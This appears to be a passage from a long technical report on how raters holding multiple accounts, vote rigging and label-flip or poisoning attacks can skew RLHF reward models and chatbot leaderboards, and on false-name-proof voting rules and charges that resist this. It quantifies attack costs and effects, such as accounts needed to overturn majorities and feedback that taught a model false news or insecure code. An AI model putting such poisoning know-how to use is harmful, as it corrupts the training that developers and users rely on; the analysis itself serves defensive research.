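Kim and colleagues tested manipulation using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When one group strategically misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite film rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 0.09 points under a version of their method that leans slightly toward popular options. Leaning further toward options with broad support makes their policy less proportional. All these tests held the population fixed, so they measure resistance to lying, not to extra accounts.

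### Weighting raters by reliability

A pipeline can also use a reliability-weighted loss, which counts each account's comparisons more or less depending on that account's record. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that reflect no real preference. They suggest looking for such answers by showing annotators the same item in different sessions or the same question in different words.

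These checks can catch careless annotators, but an annotator with firm views and four accounts may pass them all. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can look very reliable. An annotator who consistently tries to steer the model would look equally reliable.

Splitting work across accounts also helps careless raters, because it hides some of their contradictions. An account with too few repeated items to assess its consistency would keep its default weight.

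Hao and Duan update weights after every round of feedback. Each labeler states a probability that one response is better than another, and customers' later experience shows which one was. A labeler's weight starts at 1 and changes by the rule

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error)

where α sets how fast the system penalises errors. Squared error rewards honesty. Someone who believes that a response has a 70% chance of being better expects an error of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

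Hao and Duan prove that honesty is the best strategy for labelers who want as much weight as possible over time. They also prove that the system's total loss exceeds that of the best single labeler by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. Under simple averaging, this gap can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The proofs assume a fixed set of labelers. If new accounts can join with a weight of 1, a labeler can escape a bad record by opening a new account, because existing weights only fall. With 100 labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.2. Suppose 99 labelers report 80% confidence each time and are right 80% of the time, so their mean squared error is 0.16. The other labeler always reports certainty and is wrong 40% of the time, for an error of 0.40.

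After 50 rounds, each good labeler has a weight of 0.197 and the bad one has 0.015, or 0.08% of the total weight. If the bad labeler switches to a fresh account with a weight of 1, their share rises to 4.9%, about five times that of any good labeler. Four fresh accounts would give them 17%. A bad labeler could repeat this whenever their weights fell too far.

The developer could start newcomers at the current average weight. The bad labeler would then recover only an average share with each new account, but four accounts would still get four average shares. Starting newcomers at the lowest existing weight, 0.015, removes the benefit of starting over with a new account. But an honest newcomer would then have only 8% of an established labeler's weight. If both are equally accurate from then on, their weights shrink at the same rate and the newcomer never catches up.

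### Making new accounts earn their influence

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied the same dilemma in online communities. They found that people can still cooperate to a large degree when new identities are easy to create, through a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members.

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an algorithm that applies these dues to recommender systems. The algorithm, called the influence limiter and first published in 2007, tracks how each rating changes the prediction for a target user. When that user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse.

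Each account starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage they may do. The limiter scales down each new rating so that it can do no more harm than the good the account has already done plus this allowance. An account's net damage therefore can't exceed c/n, and n accounts together can't do more than c.

This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers at first. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1, that the worst possible rating would raise the error by 1, and that each honest rating would lower it by 0.1 at full influence. Assume also that scaling down a rating reduces its effect proportionally. If the designer plans for 100 fake accounts, a new account starts with 1% influence. Each honest rating raises that influence by a tenth of its current value, so the account reaches full influence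 after 49 ratings. If the designer plans for 10,000 fake accounts, it takes 97 ratings.

The table shows how much of an honest rater's potential contribution gets through. The three workloads are those of a PrivacyAlign annotator, the median Community Alignment annotator and a rater in the running example.

| Ratings by one honest rater | Planning for 100 fake accounts | Planning for 10,000 fake accounts |
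|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 67 | 43% | 0.9% |
| 120 | 68% | 28% |

A dataset with six judgments per person would therefore lose almost all of its raters' contributions. The limiter suits a small group of long-term raters much better, and it discourages them from splitting their ratings among several accounts. If the rater with 120 ratings divides them among four accounts, only 5.5% of their contribution gets through instead of 68%, because each account has to earn influence from scratch. Splitting quadruples the harm the rater can do without first being useful, but only from 0.01 to 0.04.

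The limiter also depends on a later rating that shows whether the earlier one was right. A recommender gets that rating from the target user. A developer training a shared reward model would have to supply another standard, such as the judgments of its own staff. Raters who disagree with the staff about values would then lose influence even if they were careful and honest. This is a serious drawback if the developer hired many raters to learn about such disagreements.

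Another weakness is that the limiter bounds only the net damage over all items. An attacker could gain influence through accurate judgments on programming questions and use it to do harm on a political topic. An attacker who cares only about the political topic would accept that exchange, even though the net damage stays within the bound. Resnick and Sami also note that their measure counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, so it can miss attacks that mislead the system about later ratings.

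Resnick and Sami prove that any method with this guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows at least in proportion to log(n/c), because a well-informed newcomer is hard to distinguish from someone guessing at random until both have made many ratings. The amount the limiter discards grows at the same rate, so a different design could improve on it only by a constant factor. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore its honest raters entirely.

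## What additional influence buys, and what an account costs

A rater benefits from a larger share of influence only if it changes the finished model, which depends mainly on how evenly the other raters are split.

Suppose responses A and B differ in a way that many raters care about. The rater with extra accounts favours B, while 52% of the other 99 raters' weight favours A. Under equal weight per rater, those 99 give A 51.48 votes and B 47.52. If the rater has one account, A gets 51.5% of the weight and scores 0.059 higher than B. With four accounts, A's share falls to 49.98% and the reward model scores B 0.0008 higher. These figures, and the later ones about the same 99 raters, are calculations from the running example, not published results.

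If a share p of the other raters' weight favours A, then A's lead among them is 99 × (2p − 1) votes, and the rater needs more accounts than that to win. At 52% the lead is 3.96 votes, so four accounts are enough. At 60% the rater needs 20 accounts, and at 90% they need 80. Someone with a handful of accounts can therefore overturn only narrow majorities. The number of accounts needed also grows with the workforce. With 9,999 other raters, overturning a 52% majority takes 400 accounts.

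The number of accounts needed depends on the weighting rule. With weights of √n or n/(n + 30), a rater with 120 comparisons needs 16 accounts instead of four to overturn the 52% majority. Under the pooled loss, splitting those comparisons across any number of accounts would not overturn it.

A reversed score gap also has to survive fine-tuning. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula for the fine-tuned model's behaviour:

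new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/τ)

The developer uses τ to control how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. If A and B were equally likely before fine-tuning, the model afterwards chooses A over B with probability σ((r_A − r_B)/τ). The table applies this formula to the 52% example.

| Rater's accounts | Score gap | A's probability at τ = 1 | At τ = 0.1 | At τ = 0.01 |
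|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 51.5% | 64.4% | 99.7% |
| 4 | −0.0008 | 50.0% | 49.8% | 48.1% |
| 8 | −0.076 | 48.1% | 32.0% | 0.05% |

At τ = 1, the model reproduces the split among the raters, so seven extra accounts change how often it gives each answer by only a few percentage points. At τ = 0.01, it almost always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is narrow, and adding the same seven accounts reverses that answer.

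### How many votes change a leaderboard

Public leaderboards offer the most direct evidence on close results. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulated hostile voting on a log of about 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes. Because the models are anonymous, the simulated attacker had to recognise the target from its answers, which it was assumed to do with 95% accuracy. The attacker voted only when the target seemed to be present, so the number of interactions includes the prompts on which it didn't vote as well as its votes.

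| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The study's summary figure is roughly a thousand votes, but the number needed varies a lot. The third-ranked model was hard to move partly because it already had 77,509 votes. The 696 votes that lifted the second-ranked model to first place were only 0.04% of all votes in the log, but they equalled 3.5% of the votes that model already had. An attacker's share of all votes can therefore greatly understate their influence on a single model's rank.

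Without defences, the attacker's main expense would be about $440 for software to recognise the target. If the site rejected repeated prompts, each interaction would cost about $2.20 more, adding about $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. If it limited each account to 100 interactions, the attacker would need 450 accounts. At the time of the study, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking, and it was adding logins and more bot checks.

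The researchers also tested a statistical filter that looks for accounts with unusual preferences. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those votes. Publishing slightly altered scores made these attackers easier to catch but also made the leaderboard less accurate. An annotation pipeline would have the same difficulty detecting accounts that differ from the others on only one subject.

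An attacker can also use the votes that don't involve the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank if the attacker used every pair of models that came up. The paper counts every pair as a vote, so its figure is comparable with the interactions in the table. In one demonstration, rigging raised a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised it by one.

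This works because Bradley-Terry scores depend on all the comparisons together. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) likens the model to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot and is known to be vulnerable to strategic voting. Suppose raters compare each pair of responses from A, B and C 100 times. A beats B by 52 to 48, and each of them beats C by 70 to 30. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry scores follow total wins, so A leads B by 122 to 118. If five of the votes for A over C went to C instead, A would have 117 wins and rank below B, even though it still beats B head to head. A rater who never sees A and B together can therefore affect which of them scores higher.

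*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models lead a ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) searches for such votes by estimating each vote's influence, then refitting the ranking to check the result. Because searches like this pick the most influential votes after they have been cast, someone who votes on whatever pairs the site shows will usually need more votes to change the leaders.

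### What altered preference data does to a model

A leaderboard gives each listed model one score, whereas a reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. It generalises from the traits of responses in its training data, so a rater who always rewards long answers can raise the scores of long answers in general, without having to recognise which model wrote them. But raters can't watch the reward model change as voters can watch a public ranking, and they rarely know how evenly other raters are split on a question. A small change in scores may also not visibly affect what the fine-tuned model writes.

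Experiments before 2025 mostly changed a model's style or planted hidden triggers, and often assumed an attacker who controlled both the prompts and the responses. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) let the attacker only write prompts and vote on the answers, as an ordinary chatbot user can. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a mixture of ordinary feedback and feedback that rewarded false claims. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% with none.

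Those 100 examples made up 1% of the data, which is one rater's share in the running example. The effect depended mainly on the number of hostile examples, and adding ordinary feedback barely weakened it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile examples all pushed the model in the same direction, while feedback on other subjects did little to counter that.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For false news and invented facts, hostile feedback had no effect in training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were hostile. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to instil. With 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of answers.

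The training method also mattered, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods they tried comparable. Most of the tests used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes, and with it the rate for an invented fact reached 65% in multiple-choice questions. With direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses, the rate was 11% in the same multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers.

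Given these results, a rater's overall share of influence is a poor guide to their influence on a narrow subject. If hardly anyone else's comparisons concern that subject, a rater with 120 comparisons might determine what the model learns about it from a single account. Under PrivacyAlign's limit of six samples per person, though, supplying 100 examples would take 17 accounts. Paid annotators are also at a disadvantage compared with the users in this experiment, because the pipeline often selects their prompts.

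Theory gives a less alarming answer for questions that many people have judged. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite an earlier proof that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. They themselves study an attacker who flips existing labels. For a simplified form of direct preference optimization, they prove that reaching a target model takes at least

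‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. Here g is the total pull of the honest data away from the attacker's target, and each flip can offset at most 2β of it, where β is a training setting.

This bound suggests why both findings can be right. If twice as many honest raters judge a question and split in the same proportions, g doubles and so does the minimum number of flips. But if nobody else judges that question, g can stay small however much data the developer collects on other subjects.

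An attacker may need to flip fewer labels than a developer expects. Kusaka and colleagues consider a malicious annotator and a reward model that scores a fixed set of features. The labels affect such a model only through one total per feature, so many different sets of flips produce the same result, and the attacker can look for the smallest. This reduces the number of flips most when the dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features. But their attacker can see the entire labelled dataset, and the theory allows fractional label changes. A rater who sees only the tasks in a few accounts would do worse.

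A defence can also limit the effect of individual labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels. Its method removes the K comparisons whose labels could affect training most if flipped, without trying to identify false ones. Another version only reduces their weight. The method's guarantee covers any K labels, so an attacker gains nothing under it by dividing 120 comparisons among four accounts.

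That protection assumes equal weight per comparison. Under equal weight per account, one comparison can count as much as 120, so limiting the number of flipped labels no longer limits the damage. The method also reduces accuracy even when everyone is honest. To allow for one attacker with four full accounts, the developer would set K to 480 and discard the pairs whose responses differ most, about 4% of the data.

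### When extra accounts are worth their cost

A rater who opens more accounts may gain a preferred outcome and additional pay, but has to pay for each account. With k accounts, the net gain compared with one account is

V × [ q(k) − q(1) ] + [ pay(k) − pay(1) ] − c × (k − 1)

where V is what the outcome is worth to the rater, q(k) is the chance of getting it with k accounts, and c is the cost of each added account, including the time spent on verification.

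If the rater knows how many accounts would change the outcome, the break-even number is

1 + (V + additional pay)/c

Splitting is profitable only if it requires fewer accounts than this. The next table assumes that each account costs $70, an asking price that AlgorithmWatch's reporters encountered.

| Other raters' support for A | Accounts needed for B to win | Cost of the added accounts |
|---|---|---|
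| 52% | 4 | $210 |
| 55% | 10 | $630 |
| 60% | 20 | $1,330 |
| 75% | 50 | $3,430 |
| 90% | 80 | $5,530 |

Someone who values the outcome at $500 and gets no additional pay breaks even at 8.1 accounts, enough to overturn a 54% majority but not a 55% majority.

The rater has to guess how the others will vote. Suppose the rater thinks any level of support for A between 40% and 60% is equally likely. Each added account then raises the chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points until the rater has 20 accounts. At $70 each, an added account is worth buying only if winning is worth about $2,800 or more to the rater. If the first added account is worth buying, nearly all the others up to that limit are too, because each raises the chance of winning by about the same amount.

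The extra pay from a second account can cover the price of buying it, which makes the added influence free. Under the earlier cap of 60 comparisons, a second account brought in $15 more per job, so an account bought for $70 would pay for itself after five such jobs.

A group can afford accounts that no member would buy alone. If 48 people would each pay $5 to see B win, they could cover the $210 for three extra accounts at a cost of $4.38 each. They may still fail to raise the money, because supporters of B benefit whether or not they contribute. A company with a single budget doesn't have that problem. The supporters of A can also buy accounts, and both sides may then spend money without changing the result.

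Under the pooled loss, such a group doesn't need extra accounts. Three more full workloads come to 360 comparisons, which 48 people can supply by making seven or eight more each. No identity check would catch this, since every account belongs to a different person.

All these calculations depend on c, and some voting rules, covered in the next part, are designed around a known value of it.

### What is known about the market in accounts

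AlgorithmWatch found asking prices of $25 for an Indian account on Outlier and $70 for a European one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The reporters paid the $70 and then another $30 the seller demanded, but the seller asked for $50 more and never handed over the account. An asking price may therefore be well below what a working account costs.

Renting an account takes less money up front than buying one. One worker in Kenya told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account passed on 50% of the earnings. At $35 an hour, the worker would give up $17.50 an hour, and the rent would exceed the $70 purchase price after four hours. A renter who mainly wanted influence would still earn money from the work.

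The trade in accounts seems large. One person looking for European identities claimed to obtain ten ready accounts a day, and the WhatsApp group where the reporters met this person had about 1,000 members. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them.

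Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. Such checks raise the cost of influence. If a company blocks half of all bought accounts before they do any work, each usable account costs twice as much. Blocking an account after it has submitted work stops its earnings, but its judgments still influence training unless the developer removes them from the data.

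No published study appears to have measured how splitting affects a working RLHF pipeline. Reports on the black market describe who sells and uses accounts, but not how those users judged model outputs. The poisoning experiments alter feedback without tracing it to accounts held by the same person. A vendor could help measure the effect by matching payment details across accounts. The developer could then retrain the reward model with each person's accounts merged and compare it with the original.

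## Pooling rules that never reward extra accounts, and what they give up

Weighting every comparison equally still rewards a rater who completes a full workload from each of several accounts. Rules that never reward extra accounts are called false-name-proof. Such rules exist, but unless casting extra votes takes money or effort, they have to ignore how many raters hold each opinion.

### Conditions on a voting rule

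Suppose each rater ranks the available responses without ties, and a voting rule turns any list of accounts and rankings into one winning response. The rule has to work for lists of any length, because the developer doesn't know how many people are behind the accounts. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, define the relevant conditions:

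- False-name-proofness: a rater never gets a better outcome by adding accounts that repeat the rater's own ranking.
- Strong false-name-proofness: a rater never gets a better outcome by adding accounts, whatever rankings they submit.
- Participation: a rater never gets a better outcome by staying out.
- Anonymity: exchanging the raters' names leaves the winner unchanged.
- Neutrality: renaming the responses in every ranking renames the winner in the same way.

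Most other authors use "false-name-proofness" for the stronger version. The weaker version covers only a rater who votes the same way from every account, like the one in the running example.

Without the participation condition, a rule could deter extra accounts by working against the people who vote. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a rule that picks voter 1's least favourite option whenever voter 1 votes, and a fixed option otherwise. Nobody gains from repeating a vote under this rule, but voter 1 would do better by not voting.

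### Why the number of votes can't matter

Suppose a rater adds one account with the same ranking. Under false-name-proofness, the rater likes the outcome with the copy no better than the outcome without it. Participation applies to the copy as if it were another person, so the rater, who has the same ranking, must like the outcome with the copy at least as much. Since the rankings have no ties, the two outcomes must be the same response.

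The copy can therefore also replace the original. Adding the copy doesn't change the winner, and neither does removing the original afterwards, because the original now repeats the copy's ranking. Replacing every account this way renames them all without changing the winner, so any rule that satisfies false-name-proofness and participation is anonymous.

Anonymity then rules out neutrality. Suppose one rater prefers A, another prefers B, and the rule picks A. If we swap the labels A and B, a neutral rule must pick B. But this only swaps the two raters' rankings, so an anonymous rule must still pick A. With three responses, the same contradiction arises when three raters rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. So no rule that always picks a definite winner can combine false-name-proofness, participation and neutrality.

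The step with the copy matters most to a developer. It means the winner can depend on which rankings accounts submit, but not on how many accounts submit each one.

A rule can meet the weaker version of false-name-proofness by counting each distinct opinion once. Bonifacio and Fioravanti use such a rule in a proof. Voters list the features they want, and the rule adopts a feature if more than half of the distinct lists include it. Suppose 60 raters want no extra features, 30 want only jokes and one wants only bullet points. One of the three distinct lists includes bullet points, so the rule rejects them, and repeating that list from more accounts changes nothing. But the rater who wants bullet points can open two more accounts, one asking for bullet points and jokes and the other for bullet points and emoji. Three of the five distinct lists then include bullet points, while fewer than half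 include jokes or emoji, so the rule adopts only bullet points, as the rater wanted.

In an annotation pipeline, a rater wouldn't need to plan such variations, because two accounts with 120 comparisons each will almost never give identical answers. Counting each distinct record once then amounts to giving every account equal weight, so a developer needs the strong version. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a proof that this version implies both strategyproofness and anonymity. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no rule without lotteries can have both properties if raters may hold any ranking and at least three responses can win.

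### Follow a unanimous vote, otherwise flip a coin

A developer can keep neutrality by letting chance decide some outcomes. With two responses, the argument about the copy applies to the probability that A wins, so this probability can depend only on whether everyone prefers A, everyone prefers B, or people disagree. When they disagree, neutrality requires a probability of 50%. The most responsive rule left is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise flip a fair coin. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that A then has only a 50% chance of winning even if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B.

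A supporter of A gains nothing from a second account under this unanimity rule, because one account already has as much power as a thousand. If all the other raters prefer A, one vote is enough for A to win. If the others disagree among themselves, no further vote matters. If all the others prefer B, a single vote for A forces a coin flip, and more votes for A add nothing.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that for any number of options, every neutral and anonymous rule with participation and strong false-name-proofness has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair.

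A response that every rater ranks first can still lose, because the random pair may not include it. With m responses, the pair includes it with probability 2/m, so with four responses it wins at most half the time.

The next table shows what the unanimity rule would do to the label on one pair of responses if each rater independently prefers A with a probability of 90%. With 100 raters, the chance that all of them prefer A is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. (These figures and the worked examples below are calculations from the rules, not published results, unless the text names a source.)

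| Raters on the pair | Chance that all agree | Chance of label A under the unanimity rule | Chance of label A under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 59% | 79.5% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 67.4% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 50.001% | almost 100% |

More judgments normally make a label more accurate, but under the unanimity rule they make it worse. A developer using this rule would do best to collect only one judgment per pair, but then the rater with the most accounts would judge the most pairs.

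A reward model trained on coin flips learns to give both responses about the same score. Fine-tuning then pushes the language model toward neither, so the model keeps whatever preference it had before. A single dissenting rater is enough to preserve that preference, so the finished model may still favour A or B even though the rule treats them alike.

### Yes-or-no features

A developer willing to give up neutrality can avoid the coin flips by choosing a default. For two responses, the rule could be to use A unless everyone prefers B. For a model with many features, the developer can set a default for each one, provided that raters' preferences are separable, meaning that whether a rater wants a feature doesn't depend on which other features the model has.

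Bonifacio and Fioravanti build on an earlier result about separable preferences. If a rule is strategyproof and false-name-proof, and every combination of features is possible, then it must adopt each feature either whenever at least one rater wants it or only when all of them do. If the rule also treats all features alike, it must use the same standard for every feature.

The developer could, for example, have the model add a medical disclaimer if any rater wants one, but use profanity only if every rater accepts it. Extra accounts are useless here because one account can already impose the disclaimer or veto the profanity.

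With a large workforce, such rules produce extreme outcomes. Suppose the model may discuss a topic only if all 100 raters accept it. If each rater has a 99% chance of accepting a topic, it will be allowed only 37% of the time. The result is the same if every rater accepts the topic but has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong button. Ghafouri and colleagues found that ordinary annotators often contradict themselves, so careless answers would probably decide many such votes.

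Preferences about writing are also often not separable. Suppose a rater likes jokes in plain text but dislikes them in bulleted lists. If someone else wants lists and the rule adopts any feature that anyone wants, asking for jokes gives this rater lists with jokes, which they like less than lists alone. The rater would do better to stay out, so the rule violates participation.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can avoid such problems if raters may have any preferences over combinations. They require that every combination be possible and that the rule treat features alike, use only each rater's favourite combination, and satisfy participation and the weaker version of false-name-proofness. They also prove that if even one preference that isn't separable is allowed, at least one previously suitable rule fails, though others may still work for that preference.

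### A default on a scale

On a single scale, such as answer length, raters may have single-peaked preferences, where each has an ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it is from that point in either direction. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, describe every rule for this setting that is deterministic, anonymous and false-name-proof and never picks a point outside the range of reported ideals. Each rule has a fixed default point, which it picks if the reports lie on both sides of it. Otherwise, it picks the report closest to the default.

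The seven raters in the earlier example wanted typical answers of 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 400 and 600 words. A default of 350 words gives a result of 350, a default of 50 gives 100, and a default of 1,000 gives 600. The rater who wanted 600 words could raise the ordinary median by opening extra accounts, but can't change any of these results that way.

The rule takes the median of the n accounts' reports and n − 1 fixed votes for the default. It resists extra accounts because each one also adds a fixed vote for the default. An ordinary median is equivalent to placing half of the fixed votes at each end of the scale, where they cancel out.

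The developer would set the length, and the raters could change it only if they all wanted to move it in the same direction. It would then change only by the smallest amount any rater wanted. This may suit a length that already works well, but it makes little sense for a developer who hired raters because nobody knew the right length.

Everyone else can end up much worse off. Suppose 99 raters want 300 words, one wants 100 and the default is 100. The result is 100 words, and the raters' distances from their ideal lengths total 19,800 words. At 300 words, they would total 200. Todo and colleagues prove that every false-name-proof rule, even one that uses lotteries, has a worst case that grows in proportion to the number of raters.

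These rules do better if the developer cares most about the unhappiest rater. A rule that always picks the lowest report leaves that rater at most twice as far from their ideal as the best possible length would. Todo and colleagues also study a lottery that picks the lowest and highest reports with probability 1/4 each and their midpoint with probability 1/2. The lottery lowers the factor from 2 to 1.5, measured in expected distance. It is also false-name-proof, but it still depends entirely on the two most extreme raters.

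### When an extra vote has a price

The rules so far must work even when anyone can create unlimited accounts for free. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) instead treat the cost of an identity as a variable. In their simplest example, a reward of 10 is divided equally among all identities, and each identity costs 0.1. A participant who faces three other identities earns 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. The participant earns the most, 6.8, with 14 identities.

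Giving each rater equal weight divides influence in the same way. Suppose there are 99 other accounts and the rater in the running example values influence in proportion to their share. A second account is then worth creating if it costs less than 0.98% of what full control of the model would be worth to the rater.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna propose shrinking the total reward as more identities take part. Applied to influence, this would mean giving part of the weight to the developer's default. If accounts are free and all count equally, each account's weight must at least halve whenever another account joins, or someone could gain by opening a second one. Ten accounts could then have at most 2% of the influence between them, and 100 would have practically none.

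A known cost allows a much more responsive rule. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that everyone's first vote is free and every further vote costs c, measured as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If an account costs $70 and winning is worth $500, c is 0.14. When A has at least as many votes as B and both have some, A wins with probability

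1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B)

or with certainty if the formula gives more than 1. If all the votes are for one side, that side wins.

With 60 votes for A, 40 for B and c = 0.01, A wins with probability 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.7. Buying one more vote for A would raise this to 0.71, so the buyer would gain 1% of the value of winning and pay exactly that much for it.

No other neutral, false-name-proof rule that satisfies participation can favour the leading side more strongly. A tie must give each side a 50% chance. If any extra vote raised A's chance by more than c, somebody would profit from buying it, so a lead of 20 votes can raise A's chance by at most 20c above 50%.

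The rule leaves the result to chance only if the lead is less than 1/(2c), which is 50 votes when c is 0.01. With 600 votes to 400, A is certain to win. As the number of voters grows, the typical lead grows, even if the population is evenly split, and Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1. If c is at least 0.5, the rule is majority vote.

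An RLHF pipeline, though, usually collects only a few votes on each pair. With c = 0.01, a vote of two to one gives A only a 51% chance. The developer can still use a majority vote if no single label matters much to anyone. If an account costs $70, makes 120 comparisons and earns nothing, each vote costs 58 cents, and majority vote is safe as long as no rater values winning a particular label at more than $1.17.

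For larger questions, the developer has to choose c to suit the rater with the most at stake. The table assumes that each extra account costs $70 and adds one vote.

| Highest value anyone places on winning | c | A's chance at 52 to 48 | A's chance at 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| $5,000 | 0.014 | 55.6% | 78% |
| $50,000 | 0.0014 | 50.6% | 52.8% |

If the developer assumes no one would pay more than $500 to win, the rule doesn't deter someone who would pay $5,000. In a close vote, each extra account costs that person $70 and raises their side's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, which is worth $700 to them.

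In paid annotation, an extra account can earn back its price. When it does, its effective cost is zero or negative, and the only safe rule of this kind is unanimity. A costly-vote rule would work better on a site with unpaid voters and a strict identity check.

### When supporters share the cost

The same rule fails when a group buys votes together. Wagman and Conitzer describe a two-to-two tie in which each extra vote costs c = 0.15. If both supporters of A buy an extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15, though neither would have gained by acting alone.

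To prevent this, each extra vote must add much less to A's chance. If A has k supporters, they can split the cost c of an extra vote and pay c/k each, so the vote may add at most c/k to A's chance. Wagman and Conitzer's group version adds up these smaller steps from the tie to the actual result. With a 60 to 40 vote and c = 0.01, this lowers A's chance from 70% to 50.4%.

More voters no longer solve the problem, because the probability now depends on the ratio of votes instead of the lead. In a very large electorate where a share p supports A, A's chance approaches

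1/2 + c × ln( p / (1 − p) )

as long as p is above one half and the formula gives less than 1. At c = 0.1, 60% support gives A a 54% chance however many people vote. For A to be certain of winning, it would need about 148 times as many votes as B. Wagman and Conitzer prove that at this cost, with support for A between 1/3 and 2/3, the rule picks the wrong winner at least 40% of the time in the limit.

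The group version assumes perfect coordination, which is more realistic for a company or campaign with a single budget than for strangers on an annotation platform. A developer worried about such a buyer could instead use the individual version and treat the buyer as one rater who values winning very highly.

### Charging for influence

A developer can also charge raters for their effect on the model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, without charges, every rater in its model of pooled RLHF can gain by exaggerating their preferences. A rater always gains more by exaggerating more, so no report is best.

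To stop groups from exaggerating their preferences or overstating their size, Sun and colleagues use a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others:

charge = best result for the others without the group − their result with it

Both results subtract a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that registers once then does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly. The charges are never negative, and an honest group is never charged more than the outcome is worth to it.

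They tested this with Llama-2 7B, an open language model, and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones. Without charges, a group could gain by overstating its size or reporting more extreme preferences. With charges, a group got the highest value after payment by being honest in every case they report.

Computing the charges exactly requires training another model for each group, to find the best result without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximating the charges by using intermediate versions from the main training run or by stopping the other runs early. A developer could hardly do even that for each of thousands of raters, so charges suit a model that a few organisations commission together.

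### One group that registers several times

Sun and colleagues do not analyse groups that register more than once, but their formula shows what would happen. Suppose a model chooses between A and B and starts at 50% for each. Forty people want A and 60 want B, and each of them gets a reward equal to the probability of their preferred response. If the penalty is 100 times the squared change in probability, training gives A a probability of

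1/2 + (reported supporters of A − reported supporters of B)/200

and a group that reports w members pays w²/400. With honest reports, A has a probability of 40% and its supporters pay 4 in total. If they register as four groups of ten, the model stays the same, but each group pays 0.25, for a total of 1.

Lower charges also make it worth overstating the total. For this group, the best report from each registration is 40, the group's true size, so every registration looks honest on its own. The table assumes that B's supporters register once and report honestly.

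| Registrations, each reporting 40 members | Probability of A | Total charge | Group's reward minus the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 40% | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 60% | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 80% | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 100% | 16 | 24 |

With four registrations, a minority of 40 gets its way completely and still comes out ahead after paying.

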